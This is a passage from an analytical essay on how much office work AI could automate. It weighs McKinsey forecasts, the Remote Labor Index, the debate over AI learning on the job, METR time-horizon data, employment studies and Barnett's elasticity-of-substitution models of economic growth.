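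McKinsey has an interest in these figures because it sells companies advice on automation. The 2015 article tells executives that managing automated organisations will become an important competitive advantage, and a large automatable share makes that advice seem more urgent. The McKinsey Global Institute says that no business or government commissions or funds its research, but the firm's partners fund all of it. However, the institute chose the lower of its two scenarios for its 2025 headline, which would be surprising if the firm only wanted a big number. Tech Brew's *McKinsey report* (2023) recommended treating such forecasts in general with caution, and recalled that research reports had predicted a metaverse market worth trillions before technology companies began to pull out.

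### From potential to finished work

All these figures describe what technology could do in theory. A more direct test is to give AI a whole job and see whether the result is good enough to pay for.

The Remote Labor Index does this with freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, published it in October 2025. They collected projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as design, architecture and video, and gave AI agents the same instructions and files. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agents' work. In the first results, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

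McKinsey's estimate, published a month later, was that 65 of every 100 work hours need no physical capabilities and that agents could do 44 of those 65, or about 68%. Agents have improved a great deal since, so the 2.5% figure doesn't show what they can do now. But the two figures are very far apart even though they describe technology from almost the same time.

Part of the gap arises because McKinsey scores activities one at a time, while a client pays only for a finished project. Suppose a project consists of ten activities and AI has a 68% chance of being able to do each, independently of the others. It can then finish only about 2% of such projects without help. If projects have five activities, the share is 14%.

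These numbers shouldn't be taken too seriously, because the activities that AI can do tend to occur together, which makes finished projects more common than the calculation suggests, and because the projects in the index are not a sample of all office work. But the calculation shows that both figures could be roughly right. An accurate estimate of automatable hours can still be a poor guide to how often AI can do a job from start to finish.

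### Is slow adoption the reason?

McKinsey attributes the gap between potential and use mainly to the long time firms take to adopt new technology. Electricity took more than 30 years to spread. In 2023, only about one in five companies ran most of their applications in the cloud, according to McKinsey Global Institute, even though it had been widely available since the mid-2000s.

These precedents are good evidence that adoption would be slow even if the technology were perfect. McKinsey's forecasts allow for this delay. In 2017 it expected half of working time to be automated between 2035 and 2070, with a midpoint around 2053. In 2023 it moved the range to between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045. Because the range spans 30 years, almost any level of use in 2026 is compatible with the forecast. A small effect on the economy could be due to slow adoption or to an estimate of potential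 that is much too high.

The Remote Labor Index helps separate the two explanations. Its agents didn't have to wait for a company to approve a budget, retrain its staff or replace its software, yet they still failed at nearly all the projects. So slow adoption could not have been the whole explanation, at least in late 2025. Patel also rejects the slow-adoption explanation, for reasons given in the next section.

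Individual workers have also adopted AI much faster than companies. The same McKinsey report cites a 2024 Microsoft survey in which about 75% of knowledge workers used AI tools in some form, even where their employers had not formally introduced them. Many people have tried AI and still do most of their work themselves, so not having tried it seems unlikely to be the main reason they haven't handed over more work. However, using a tool to draft an email is very different from handing over a job, and individuals can't reorganise a company around AI on their own.

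### Is it too expensive?

Cost is a convincing explanation for the 13 points that McKinsey assigns to robots. An advanced humanoid robot costs between $150,000 and $500,000 in the US, and McKinsey thinks the price would have to fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 before companies bought them in large numbers. Most humanoid robots can work for only two to four hours on one charge. Other kinds of robot are cheaper, but these figures show that a laboratory demonstration can leave out major practical limits such as price and battery life.

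The explanation is weaker for software. Chui and colleagues modelled automation in several industries and found that the benefits were typically three to ten times the cost. Either firms passed up enormous profits for years by automating slowly, or the model left out some of the costs or overstated the benefits. An outside model could easily underestimate the cost of redesigning a process and checking a machine's work.

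In 2025, McKinsey estimated that automation could be worth $2.9 trillion a year to the US by 2030. To get this figure, it added up the wages for the hours that firms would automate in its midpoint scenario. The estimate measures the cost of the human labour that machines would free. It doesn't subtract the cost of the machines or account for whether firms find other work for the people, so a firm could automate many hours and see little change in its profits.

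### Requirements that are not on the list

If work needs something that isn't on the consultants' list of capabilities, the estimate will be too high, and better ratings can't correct it.

Chui and colleagues note, for example, that pilots actively steer for only three to seven minutes of many flights, while the autopilot does the rest. On a two-hour flight, the autopilot therefore does at least 94% of the steering. Airlines still put pilots in the cockpit for the whole journey because someone has to notice when things go wrong, handle situations the autopilot can't, and take responsibility for the outcome. An estimate based on steering time would miss nearly all of this work.

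In 2025 McKinsey Global Institute listed what machines would still need to match people entirely. Some items, such as fine motor skills and coordination, were among the 18 capabilities of 2015. New items included adapting across contexts, exercising moral judgement and taking responsibility for outcomes, "all at acceptable cost and risk". Customers, students and patients also often prefer to deal with a person, and making machines more capable would not change that preference.

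The law imposes only some of these requirements. McKinsey found that the law requires at least one skill in roughly 10% of US occupations, mostly in fields such as healthcare and legal services. In most other occupations, employers are freer to let a machine take responsibility if they trust it enough.

The list of 18 also has no entry for learning on the job. The closest is "recognizing known patterns", which the consultants describe as supervised learning, or training a system on labelled examples. A new employee gradually learns which clients need careful handling, which figures in the accounts are unreliable and what the boss means by "soon". O\*NET doesn't list this learning as a separate activity because people do it while doing all the others. A method based on what each activity requires on an ordinary day can therefore rate a machine as fully capable even if it never improves at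 the job.

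## How much office work could AI do without learning on the job?

Dwarkesh Patel thinks the learning missing from McKinsey's list is the main thing keeping AI out of office jobs. He came to this view while making his podcast. By June 2025, he had spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools to help produce it. He asked the models to make automatic transcripts readable, pick out clips worth posting online, and write essays with him one passage at a time. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these tasks, which should suit a language model about as well as any office work does because they are short and self-contained, with text as both input and output.

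A new employee might also start at 5 out of 10, but they get better. Patel's editors improved by noticing small things for themselves and thinking about what the audience liked and what excited him. He could improve a model's work only by rewriting the prompt, which in his experience helped far less. So he still paid a person to tidy transcripts, even though Claude Opus 4, then a new model, could technically do it.

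He compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student only one attempt. When the first student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the teacher's notes and tries to play Charlie Parker with no other preparation. However good the notes become, no student learns to play, because none of them gets to practise.

### What the 25% refers to

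Patel guessed that less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away if AI progress stopped altogether. He added that that figure wouldn't change much for a different system, one trained on more data but still unable to learn on the job.

If progress stopped, models would still be bad at learning on the job, and at everything else they were bad at in June 2025. In the same essay, Patel says AI agents were also poor at operating a computer as a person does, by clicking through websites and programs. He expected this to take years to fix, because developers have few recordings of computer use to train on, and because an agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the job right. This weakness may be why some of the jobs in his scenario survive.

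More data would close some of those gaps, but AI still couldn't learn on the job. Patel gave no separate percentage for this case and said only that we would be in a "substantially similar position", so the 25% applies to the case where AI stops improving.

That figure can't measure the value of learning alone. Suppose today's AI can do 25 out of 100 office jobs and lacks only two capabilities, learning and computer use.

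| What blocks the other 75 jobs | Jobs AI could do if it gained only learning | Jobs AI could do if it gained only computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of learning alone | 100 | 25 |
| Lack of both, in every job | 25 | 25 |
| Lack of computer use alone | 25 | 100 |

Today's AI can do 25 jobs in every row, although the number that learning would add ranges from none to 75. If Patel is right that AI could learn computer use from data and that this would still change little, computer use can't be the only obstacle. Learning could still be either the only obstacle or one of two.

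Patel seems to think the inability to learn on the job is close to the only bottleneck, since he expects a "huge discontinuity" in the value of models once they learn continuously. His forecasts don't require this. He gives even odds that by 2028 AI will be able to do his small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing receipts on different websites and emailing people for missing invoices. He gives even odds that by 2032 AI will learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person, in any white-collar work. If computer use does come first, learning could bring a large jump in 2032 because it was the last gap to close.

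### Would data on office tasks be enough?

Patel was answering Trenton Bricken, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, whom he had interviewed on the podcast with Bricken's colleague Sholto Douglas. Bricken said that even if AI progress stalled, we should expect AI to automate white-collar tasks within five years, because the tasks are so valuable and data on them is so easy to collect.

In Bricken's scenario, progress stalls less completely than in Patel's, because developers keep collecting data and training on it, and only their methods stop improving. The 25% figure therefore doesn't contradict Bricken, though Patel's claim that more data would change little does, and Patel doesn't quantify that claim. The two also count different things. Bricken talks about tasks, and Patel agrees that AI will automate many of them but denies that it could work as an employee. If AI did most office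 tasks and few people lost their jobs, both could claim to have been right.

Six months later, in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) gave a better example of a problem he thinks data can't fix. A biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that this was a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel objects that someone would have to build one training process for the way this lab prepares its slides and another for the lab's next small task, whereas people are valuable because they learn such tasks without a custom-built training process.

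So data may be cheap for tasks that millions of people do and far too expensive for tasks that only one lab does. Patel and Bricken disagree mainly about how much office time goes to the second kind of task, and neither gives an estimate. Bricken's five-year forecast runs until 2030.

### Is something else the main obstacle?

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about continual learning, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of Patel's argument too. In a comment on Patel's June essay, he said he also doubted that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress.

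Greenblatt disputed the diagnosis. His example was software engineering, where agents in mid-2025 couldn't match what a person does in three hours, usually because they were bad at acting on their own or got confused. A person can learn little about a job in three hours, so a lack of learning can't explain much of the difference. He thought learning might well be the obstacle in Patel's podcast tasks, but that a simple round of extra training would fix that. Nobody had yet turned such training into a product that was easy to use.

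He also thought the learning gap was one of degree. On his account, people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and then adjusting. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, is broadly similar. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example, but both weaknesses are shrinking.

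Even if AI can learn on the job, it may still be unable to do the job if it needs far more examples than a person does. If a model needs a thousand corrections to learn what an editor learns from five, a small office will never produce enough of them.

Greenblatt's arithmetic also suggests that most office work doesn't require learning as well as a person does. An AI bookkeeper, for example, could learn far more slowly than a person and still learn fast enough to do the job. He put the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations and expected training runs to reach 10^27 soon, which is about 3,000 lifetimes. A model that learned as efficiently as the best people, with that much computation, would quickly become vastly superhuman. He therefore expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn that efficiently.

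### Could automated coding bring learning sooner?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, found that he and Patel hardly disagreed about taxes. They disagreed about learning on the job, which Kokotajlo gave AI even odds of achieving by the end of 2028. He expected AI to surpass the best human programmers around early 2028 and then speed up research so much that an advance that had seemed due in 2032 would arrive later that year. In his account, developers start by retraining their models on recent work every week, then every day, and later replace this clumsy method with a better one, so no sudden breakthrough has to come first.

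In December Patel called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would find the algorithm behind general intelligence, which people have been looking for for most of a century. He also pointed out that AI companies were paying to train models to use web browsers and Excel. He argued that they wouldn't need to do this if they were about to automate their own research, or if their models could learn these skills on the job.

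The spreadsheet argument is weak, because customers pay for spreadsheet skills now, whatever the company expects in three years. The comparison with children is more serious, but engineers regularly build machines that do things the engineers can't. An automated researcher would need good judgement about which ideas to pursue, and on that point the evidence from late 2026 favours Patel. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

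The evidence on speed favours Kokotajlo. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI. If research on learning had also run at double speed since October 2025 and continued to, Patel's date of 2032 would move to about early 2029, close to Kokotajlo's. However, METR measured progress on tasks that are easy to check, so its estimate may not apply to learning a job, where success is hard to check.

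### Are users giving up too early?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, disagrees with Patel in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He thinks today's models would transform the economy even if AI progress stopped, because people would gradually build work around what the models can do. He would also be inclined to bet on earlier dates than Patel's for when AI will be able to do taxes and learn on the job.

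Mowshowitz also thinks Patel could get much more out of the models he has, and Patel's own experience supports this. When Patel wrote an essay with a model, its first few suggestions were bad. He rewrote a paragraph and showed the model the result, and its suggestions for the next paragraph were good. The model lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. But it had learned this from text alone, so Mowshowitz asks why Patel doesn't save such corrections and start each session with them.

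One problem with the saxophone comparison, in which written instructions are never enough, is that the student is a beginner, while a language model already writes fluently. A professional saxophonist would understand a written comment like "slower here", even though it would be useless to someone who has never held a saxophone.

Patel would reply that notes leave things out. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, condenses long sessions into a summary, and he found that it would then undo an improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggests writing the reason into the code as a comment, as programmers do for each other, though he admits he doesn't know whether this works yet. It can only work when someone realises in advance that the reason will matter, whereas a good editor also remembers many things that nobody thought to write down.

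Mowshowitz also compares the investment in training people with the investment in making AI useful. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and about four years of residency, and many other employees take years to bring in more than they cost. Patel spent a hundred hours, or two and a half working weeks, across several tools. Most firms have no reason to invest more while models improve so quickly, but they might if progress stopped. Results from 2025 could therefore understate what frozen models would eventually do.

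Finally, Mowshowitz doubts that a podcast is a good guide to white-collar work. He considers Patel an exceptional performer and thinks that office workers spend most of their hours on much more routine work. This seems right, and it weakens the 25% estimate more than any argument about learning does, because Patel extrapolated from a few creative tasks in one small business to all white-collar employment.

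### Patel's answer on slow adoption

In his December essay, Patel called the slow-adoption explanation "cope", an excuse that hides what the models can't do. Skilled immigrants join a new economy and start working straight away. AI with the same abilities would be even easier to hire, because it could read all of a firm's messages and documents in minutes, and copying a proven worker avoids the risk of a bad hire. Firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on such workers, but AI companies earned far less than that.

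This is good evidence that AI in late 2025 lacked something important. But Patel compares AI with an immigrant who has every human ability, so the low revenue could come from unreliable computer use or poor judgement just as easily as from an inability to learn on the job.

Patel more or less concedes this. He says if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 model in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. He expects AI companies to make significant progress on continual learning by 2030 and to earn hundreds of billions of dollars. He also expects that he will then be saying other abilities are still missing.

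### What could AI systems learn by late 2026?

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel still described AI systems as carrying knowledge between sessions by writing notes in text files. He still thought this didn't let them do whole jobs as well as people.

Firms were trying to improve on this. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) describes a start-up whose software learns how an organisation works, including its unwritten habits, and uses this to improve each prompt before it reaches the main model. The main model stays the same, so this is a more elaborate form of note-taking. According to the article, the models that firms use don't learn continuously, and staff have to guide them repeatedly, like new employees. The company sells a remedy, so it has a reason to stress the problem. But its chief scientist, Mark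 Girolami, attributes the problem mainly to how people design and deploy AI systems, which is closer to Mowshowitz's view than to Patel's.

Other companies retrain the model itself. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that customers of the start-up Trajectory connect a freely available model to their work software, collect feedback on its output and let the platform retrain it automatically. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, uses Trajectory to teach models the finer points of analysing contracts. This looks very much like the easy product that Greenblatt found missing in 2025. Its use shows that firms want models to learn from their work, but does not show that the models learn as well as a junior lawyer would.

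In October 2026 Google Research described a method that gives a model periods of "sleep". While awake, the model holds new information in short-term memory. During sleep it takes no input, moves this information into newly activated parts of its network to avoid overwriting older knowledge, then practises on examples it has generated itself. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reports that a model trained this way learned to translate several unfamiliar languages in turn with almost no loss of the earlier ones, while models trained with standard methods forgot them. This matters because forgetting is one of the main obstacles to lasting learning. But learning a language from training material is a much better defined problem than working out what a boss wants, and the method was still at the research stage.

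Models had become very fast at learning within a session. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar puzzle environments to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and it needed about half as many actions per level as human solvers, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. It scored 62.7% with the standard software that the test's organisers use to compare models. Even that score makes it hard to argue that models can't learn new things at all. But the environments are closed and predictable, and a player can forget each one after finishing it. The test therefore doesn't measure the longer-term learning that Patel wants from an AI video editor, which he would judge by how well it understands his channel after six months.

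### What do longer tasks tell us?

METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Success rates can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's older test. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

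The table gives estimates from a larger test that METR (2026) published in January.

| Model | 50% time horizon in minutes | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 101 | 58–170 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170–729 |

METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so the exact values have since changed a little. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Long tasks were already a weak point in January, when the test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the rest would take.

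*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's next update, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

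The rise from 101 minutes to a 40-hour week is about 24-fold, though the comparison is rough because the tests differ. Claude Opus 4 is the model that Patel named in June 2025. Models made this progress without learning on the job as an employee does, so something else must have been the main obstacle for self-contained software tasks. This supports Greenblatt's argument.

METR's test is much weaker evidence about the jobs that Patel had in mind. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are designed to require no background knowledge, so the test leaves out most of what people learn on the job. The fair comparison is with a new hire or a freelancer, and an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work.

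For the same reason, a horizon of one week doesn't settle Patel's bet on taxes, even though he also set his standard at a week of a manager's time. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results of most of them. A business owner also wants the taxes done right much more than half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other fields, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar growth from different starting levels. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

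Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI systems complete far shorter tasks in real work inside OpenAI and Google than they do in tests. He says the length of real research task that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the well-known forecasts imply. This gap between tests and real work could come from a lack of learning on the job, vague instructions, or goals that nobody can score automatically, and Naam's comparison doesn't separate these causes.

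### Have office workers lost their jobs?

Since June 2025, developers have trained models on far more examples of office work, but the models still don't learn on the job as people do. This period is the closest thing to a test of Patel's claim about data, although methods improved too, so the models had more help than extra data alone.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month, and found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in their sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

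This fits Patel's view that AI without learning takes away few jobs. It fits Bricken's nearly as well, because only one of his five years had passed and firms can take years to reorganise. Patel's 25% is also a guess about what would happen eventually, so a small loss so far can't confirm it.

Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

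The three economists' summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), suggests that AI is good at using knowledge that people have written down and worse at using knowledge that comes from practice. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely heavily on written knowledge and rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely more on practice.

Patel's argument is about how fast workers can learn, but the economists measured what workers already know. A 23-year-old may know little about the job but learn quickly. If firms valued new employees mainly for their ability to learn, those employees should have been the last people AI could replace. Perhaps firms hire juniors largely for the routine work they can do in their first year, which AI can now do too. Firms may also be saving money now and leaving themselves with fewer experienced workers in ten years.

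AI may not be the cause at all. The gap shrinks when the economists allow for education, some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in the ADP data. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the US and UK, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of that year, so any effect that began much earlier must have had another cause.

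## How much could output grow if AI did only computer work?

Suppose AI could learn on the job as well as any employee and do all remote work, but no physical work. In an article for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett describes two scenarios for this case, one in which US output doubles and one in which it rises more than tenfold. He thinks the larger rise is more likely, and he doesn't rule out a hundredfold one.

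Both scenarios start from the same share of remote work and add the same amount of AI. They differ only in how easily remote work can replace physical work.

### Which work counts as remote?

Barnett's figure of 34% comes from a language model's labels for O\*NET tasks. He checked only a small random sample of the labels by hand. Dingel and Neiman classified whole jobs, using workers' answers to surveys. They ruled out a job as remote if, for example, the average worker used email less than once a month, or if most workers were outdoors every day. A job can pass these tests and still include many tasks that people prefer to do in person, so it isn't surprising that whole jobs look more remote in their study than in Barnett's.

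Barnett's calculation uses the share of income that comes from remote work, which neither count measures exactly. A count of tasks gives that share only if every task is worth the same. Remote jobs pay better than average: the 37% of jobs that Dingel and Neiman count as remote account for 46% of wages. So 34% is probably too low, though it's hard to say by how much.

### The production function

A production function gives total output for any combination of inputs. Barnett's is

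Y = A[aR^r + (1 − a)N^r]^(1/r),

where Y is output, R is the amount of remote work, N is the amount of non-remote work and A is the general level of technology. The share parameter a is 0.34. If we measure everything as a multiple of today's level, then Y, R, N and A all start at 1. The exponent r sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r).

The elasticity, σ, measures how strongly firms respond to relative prices. If remote work becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical work, the ratio of remote to physical work that firms use rises by about σ%. If σ is 2, the ratio rises by about 2%, so remote work's share of spending grows despite its lower price. If σ is 0.5, the ratio rises by only about 0.5%, and the share shrinks.

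Barnett illustrates the difference with farming and textiles. Farms became far more productive, but people want only a limited amount of food, so agriculture shrank from most of the economy in many pre-industrial societies to 1–2% of the US economy today. When powered looms made cloth cheaper in Britain, people bought so much more of it that textiles became a larger part of the economy.

### From 1.5 times to 300 times

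The table shows what the formula gives for a = 0.34 if nobody changes jobs. Each entry is output as a multiple of today's.

| Elasticity | 10% more remote work | 100 times as much | 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| 0.75 | 1.03 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 4.8 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 16 | 130 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 26 | 241 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 31 | 303 |

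When the elasticity is below 1, output has a ceiling. At 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.34/R + 0.66/N). As remote work grows, 0.34/R approaches zero and output approaches 1/0.66, or about 1.52, however many AI systems there are. At an elasticity of 10, r is 0.9, and a thousandfold rise in remote work raises output to (0.34 × 501 + 0.66)^(1/0.9), or about 303.

Barnett's cautious scenario uses an elasticity of 0.5 but gives a result above 1.52 because he assumes that half of the workers AI displaces move to non-remote work. If 34 of every 100 workers do remote work, 17 of them join the other 66. N then rises to 83/66, or about 1.26, and the ceiling rises to about 1.9.

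Whether the elasticity is above or below 1 matters much more than whether it is 4 or 13. Raising it from 4 to 10 increases the thousandfold result by only a quarter, while raising it from 0.5 to 2 increases it 86-fold.

An economist who had seen only small changes in remote work could hardly tell an economy that would grow 300-fold from one that would stall at 1.2 times its current size. With 10% more remote work, output rises by about 3% in every row of the table, because a small percentage increase in an input raises output by roughly that percentage times the input's share of income.

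Barnett pictures the thousandfold rise as tens of billions of digital workers running in data centres. He estimated that ten billion of them would need the equivalent of about 250 million Nvidia H100 chips, which he thought the industry could reach in the early 2030s. If output doubled over a decade, growth would average more than 7% a year, and if it rose tenfold, more than 25%. He considers his method conservative in one respect, because it leaves out the better technology that so many additional researchers would presumably invent.

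### What does the pandemic tell us?

In 2020 about a third of US workers switched to working from home. GDP fell by about 9% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, less than many economists had predicted. Barnett thinks much of that fall came from people who stopped working altogether, and he concludes that remote work can easily replace in-person work. When he fitted his production function to US data since 2008, he got an elasticity of 12.9, though he warns against relying much on the exact value.

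The shift to remote work in 2020 is weak evidence for a high elasticity. An accountant who fills in the same spreadsheet at home hasn't replaced any physical work with remote work, because her task could always have been done remotely. Cleaners and surgeons couldn't take their work home. The tasks that moved online were the easiest ones to move, so we can't infer much from them about the rest. The US government also spent heavily to support the economy in 2020, which makes the switch look less economically damaging than it was. Barnett himself points out that GDP may miss losses of quality, for example when a doctor sees patients by video.

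Barnett also considers a different explanation, that far more than a third of tasks can be done remotely and people had worked in offices only because it made them slightly more productive. He argues that his conclusion would still hold, since AI could then do a larger share of all work.

However, it makes a large difference in his own formula. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) cites an estimate that 60% of workers could telework at the height of the pandemic. If a is 0.6 and the elasticity is 0.5, the ceiling is 2.5 times today's output, or 4.4 times if half of the displaced workers move to physical work. Either would still be a very large change, but far less than 300 times.

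### Are graduates a good stand-in for AI?

Barnett also looks at the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers, which measures how easily one group can replace the other, reasoning that remote work is mostly mental and often requires a degree. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most were between 1 and 3. It also found that studies with low estimates were more likely to be published, which suggests a true value closer to 4.

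The studies probably overstate how easily AI without a body could replace physical work, because graduates can do physical work themselves. If a firm runs short of warehouse staff, a graduate can carry boxes, but an AI system that does only computer work can't. Much skilled work also requires someone to be physically present. Kording and Marinescu give the examples of surgery, arguing a case in court and teaching in a classroom.

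Barnett's cautious value of 0.5 comes from estimates of how readily people substitute other goods for food. He considers this a pessimistic lower bound because people need food to survive. But the figure he uses was an assumption in a study of inflation in developing countries and doesn't seem to rest on solid measurements. Estimates of how easily US industries can replace one purchased input with another are much closer to zero. If the elasticity between remote and physical work were 0.3, the ceiling would fall from 1.52 to 1.19.

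### Would the elasticity stay the same?

We might not be able to predict the effect of a thousandfold change even with a perfect measurement of today's elasticity. One of Barnett's critics showed this with a model of two industries, accounting and bricklaying. Both use some remote and some physical work, and within each industry the two can hardly replace each other. But customers are quite willing to buy accounting instead of bricklaying, so the economy can use more remote work by shifting production towards accounting.

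The elasticity for the whole economy is a weighted average of the elasticity between the two products and the elasticities within the industries, with weights that shift as the economy changes. The table shows two versions of the model, which differ mainly in how much physical work accounting requires.

| | Accounting needs 1% physical work | Accounting needs 25% physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Remote share of bricklaying's costs | 1% | 25% |
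| Elasticity between the two products | 10 | 44 |
| Elasticity within each industry | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Elasticity for the whole economy at the start | 9.6 | 10.1 |
| Output after a thousandfold rise in remote work | more than 50 times | about 2.3 times |

Both economies start with an elasticity close to Barnett's optimistic value of 10 and at first grow much as his formula predicts. As remote work gets cheaper, physical workers move from bricklaying to accounting, where each supports much more remote work. Once they have all moved, no workers are left to support additional remote work, and the elasticity for the whole economy falls towards 0.01.

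In the 25% version, the economy's output stalls at roughly 2.3 times its starting level. Accounting starts with 34% of all spending, and a quarter of its costs are for physical work, so it uses 8.5 of the economy's 58 points of physical work. Moving all 58 points into accounting multiplies its output by 6.8, and 6.8 times 34% is about 2.3. The economy reaches this limit when remote work has grown only about fourfold. In the 1% version, accounting needs so little physical work that it can expand much further.

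The example has a small flaw, because its 25% version starts with remote work earning 42% of income instead of Barnett's 34%. Reducing accounting's share of spending to 18% fixes this. If we also keep the starting elasticity near 10, the ceiling rises to about 2.6, but the conclusion doesn't change.

The model shows that an economy can have a high elasticity today and still hit a low ceiling, but not that the real economy will. An elasticity of 44 means that people would readily accept a set of accounts in place of a house. If the model assumed more realistic tastes, its elasticity would be low from the start. The pandemic evidence also gives little reason to think the real elasticity is anywhere near 10.

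Barnett corrected an error in his graphs that the critic had pointed out and added the assumption about displaced workers, but his published estimate still uses one constant elasticity. *GATE* (2025), a larger model of AI and economic growth, also uses one, though its developers acknowledge that the real pattern is probably much more complex and changes over time.

### Weak links

Many economists who study growth start from the opposite assumption to Barnett's. They describe production as a chain of tasks that is only as strong as its weakest links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share *s* of GDP, while everything else stayed the same. Output would be multiplied by

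(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

This is the ceiling in Barnett's formula, with *s* in place of a. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work earns a third of GDP, close to Barnett's 34%. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, doing all of that work with infinite productivity raises output by less than 20%. At 0.5 the gain is 50%, and at 0.75 output rises to 3.4 times its current level. So they and Barnett broadly agree on the equation and the amount of work, and differ almost entirely on the elasticity.

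As evidence for 0.3, Jones and Tonetti cite a review that puts the average elasticity between capital and labour at that value, and other studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. In their model, the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour, because firms can also respond to prices by automating more tasks. Research on how industries depend on one another also uses low values. In an influential calibration, David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi assumed an elasticity of 0.9 between the products that consumers buy, 0.5 between an industry's purchased inputs and its own labour and capital, and only 0.001 among the purchased inputs themselves.

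Jones and Tonetti also look at computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Computing's share of income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen sharply.

The falling share may be weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because for most of that time computers could do only a narrow range of cognitive tasks and needed people for the rest. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. AI that could do all remote work would remove this bottleneck. The falling share shows that computing alone couldn't replace everything else, but physical work may not have been the constraint.

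The evidence on capital and labour has a similar problem, since it concerns the elasticity of substitution between machines and people, not between remote and physical work. Nobody in this debate has measured the latter. Still, a value below 1 seems more plausible for very large changes, because it is hard to imagine the economy growing 300-fold while the amount of building, nursing, farming and transport stays the same.

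### Removing the weak links one by one

These calculations may also be too pessimistic because they hold the set of automated tasks fixed. Jones and Tonetti find that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even if existing machines had improved just as fast.

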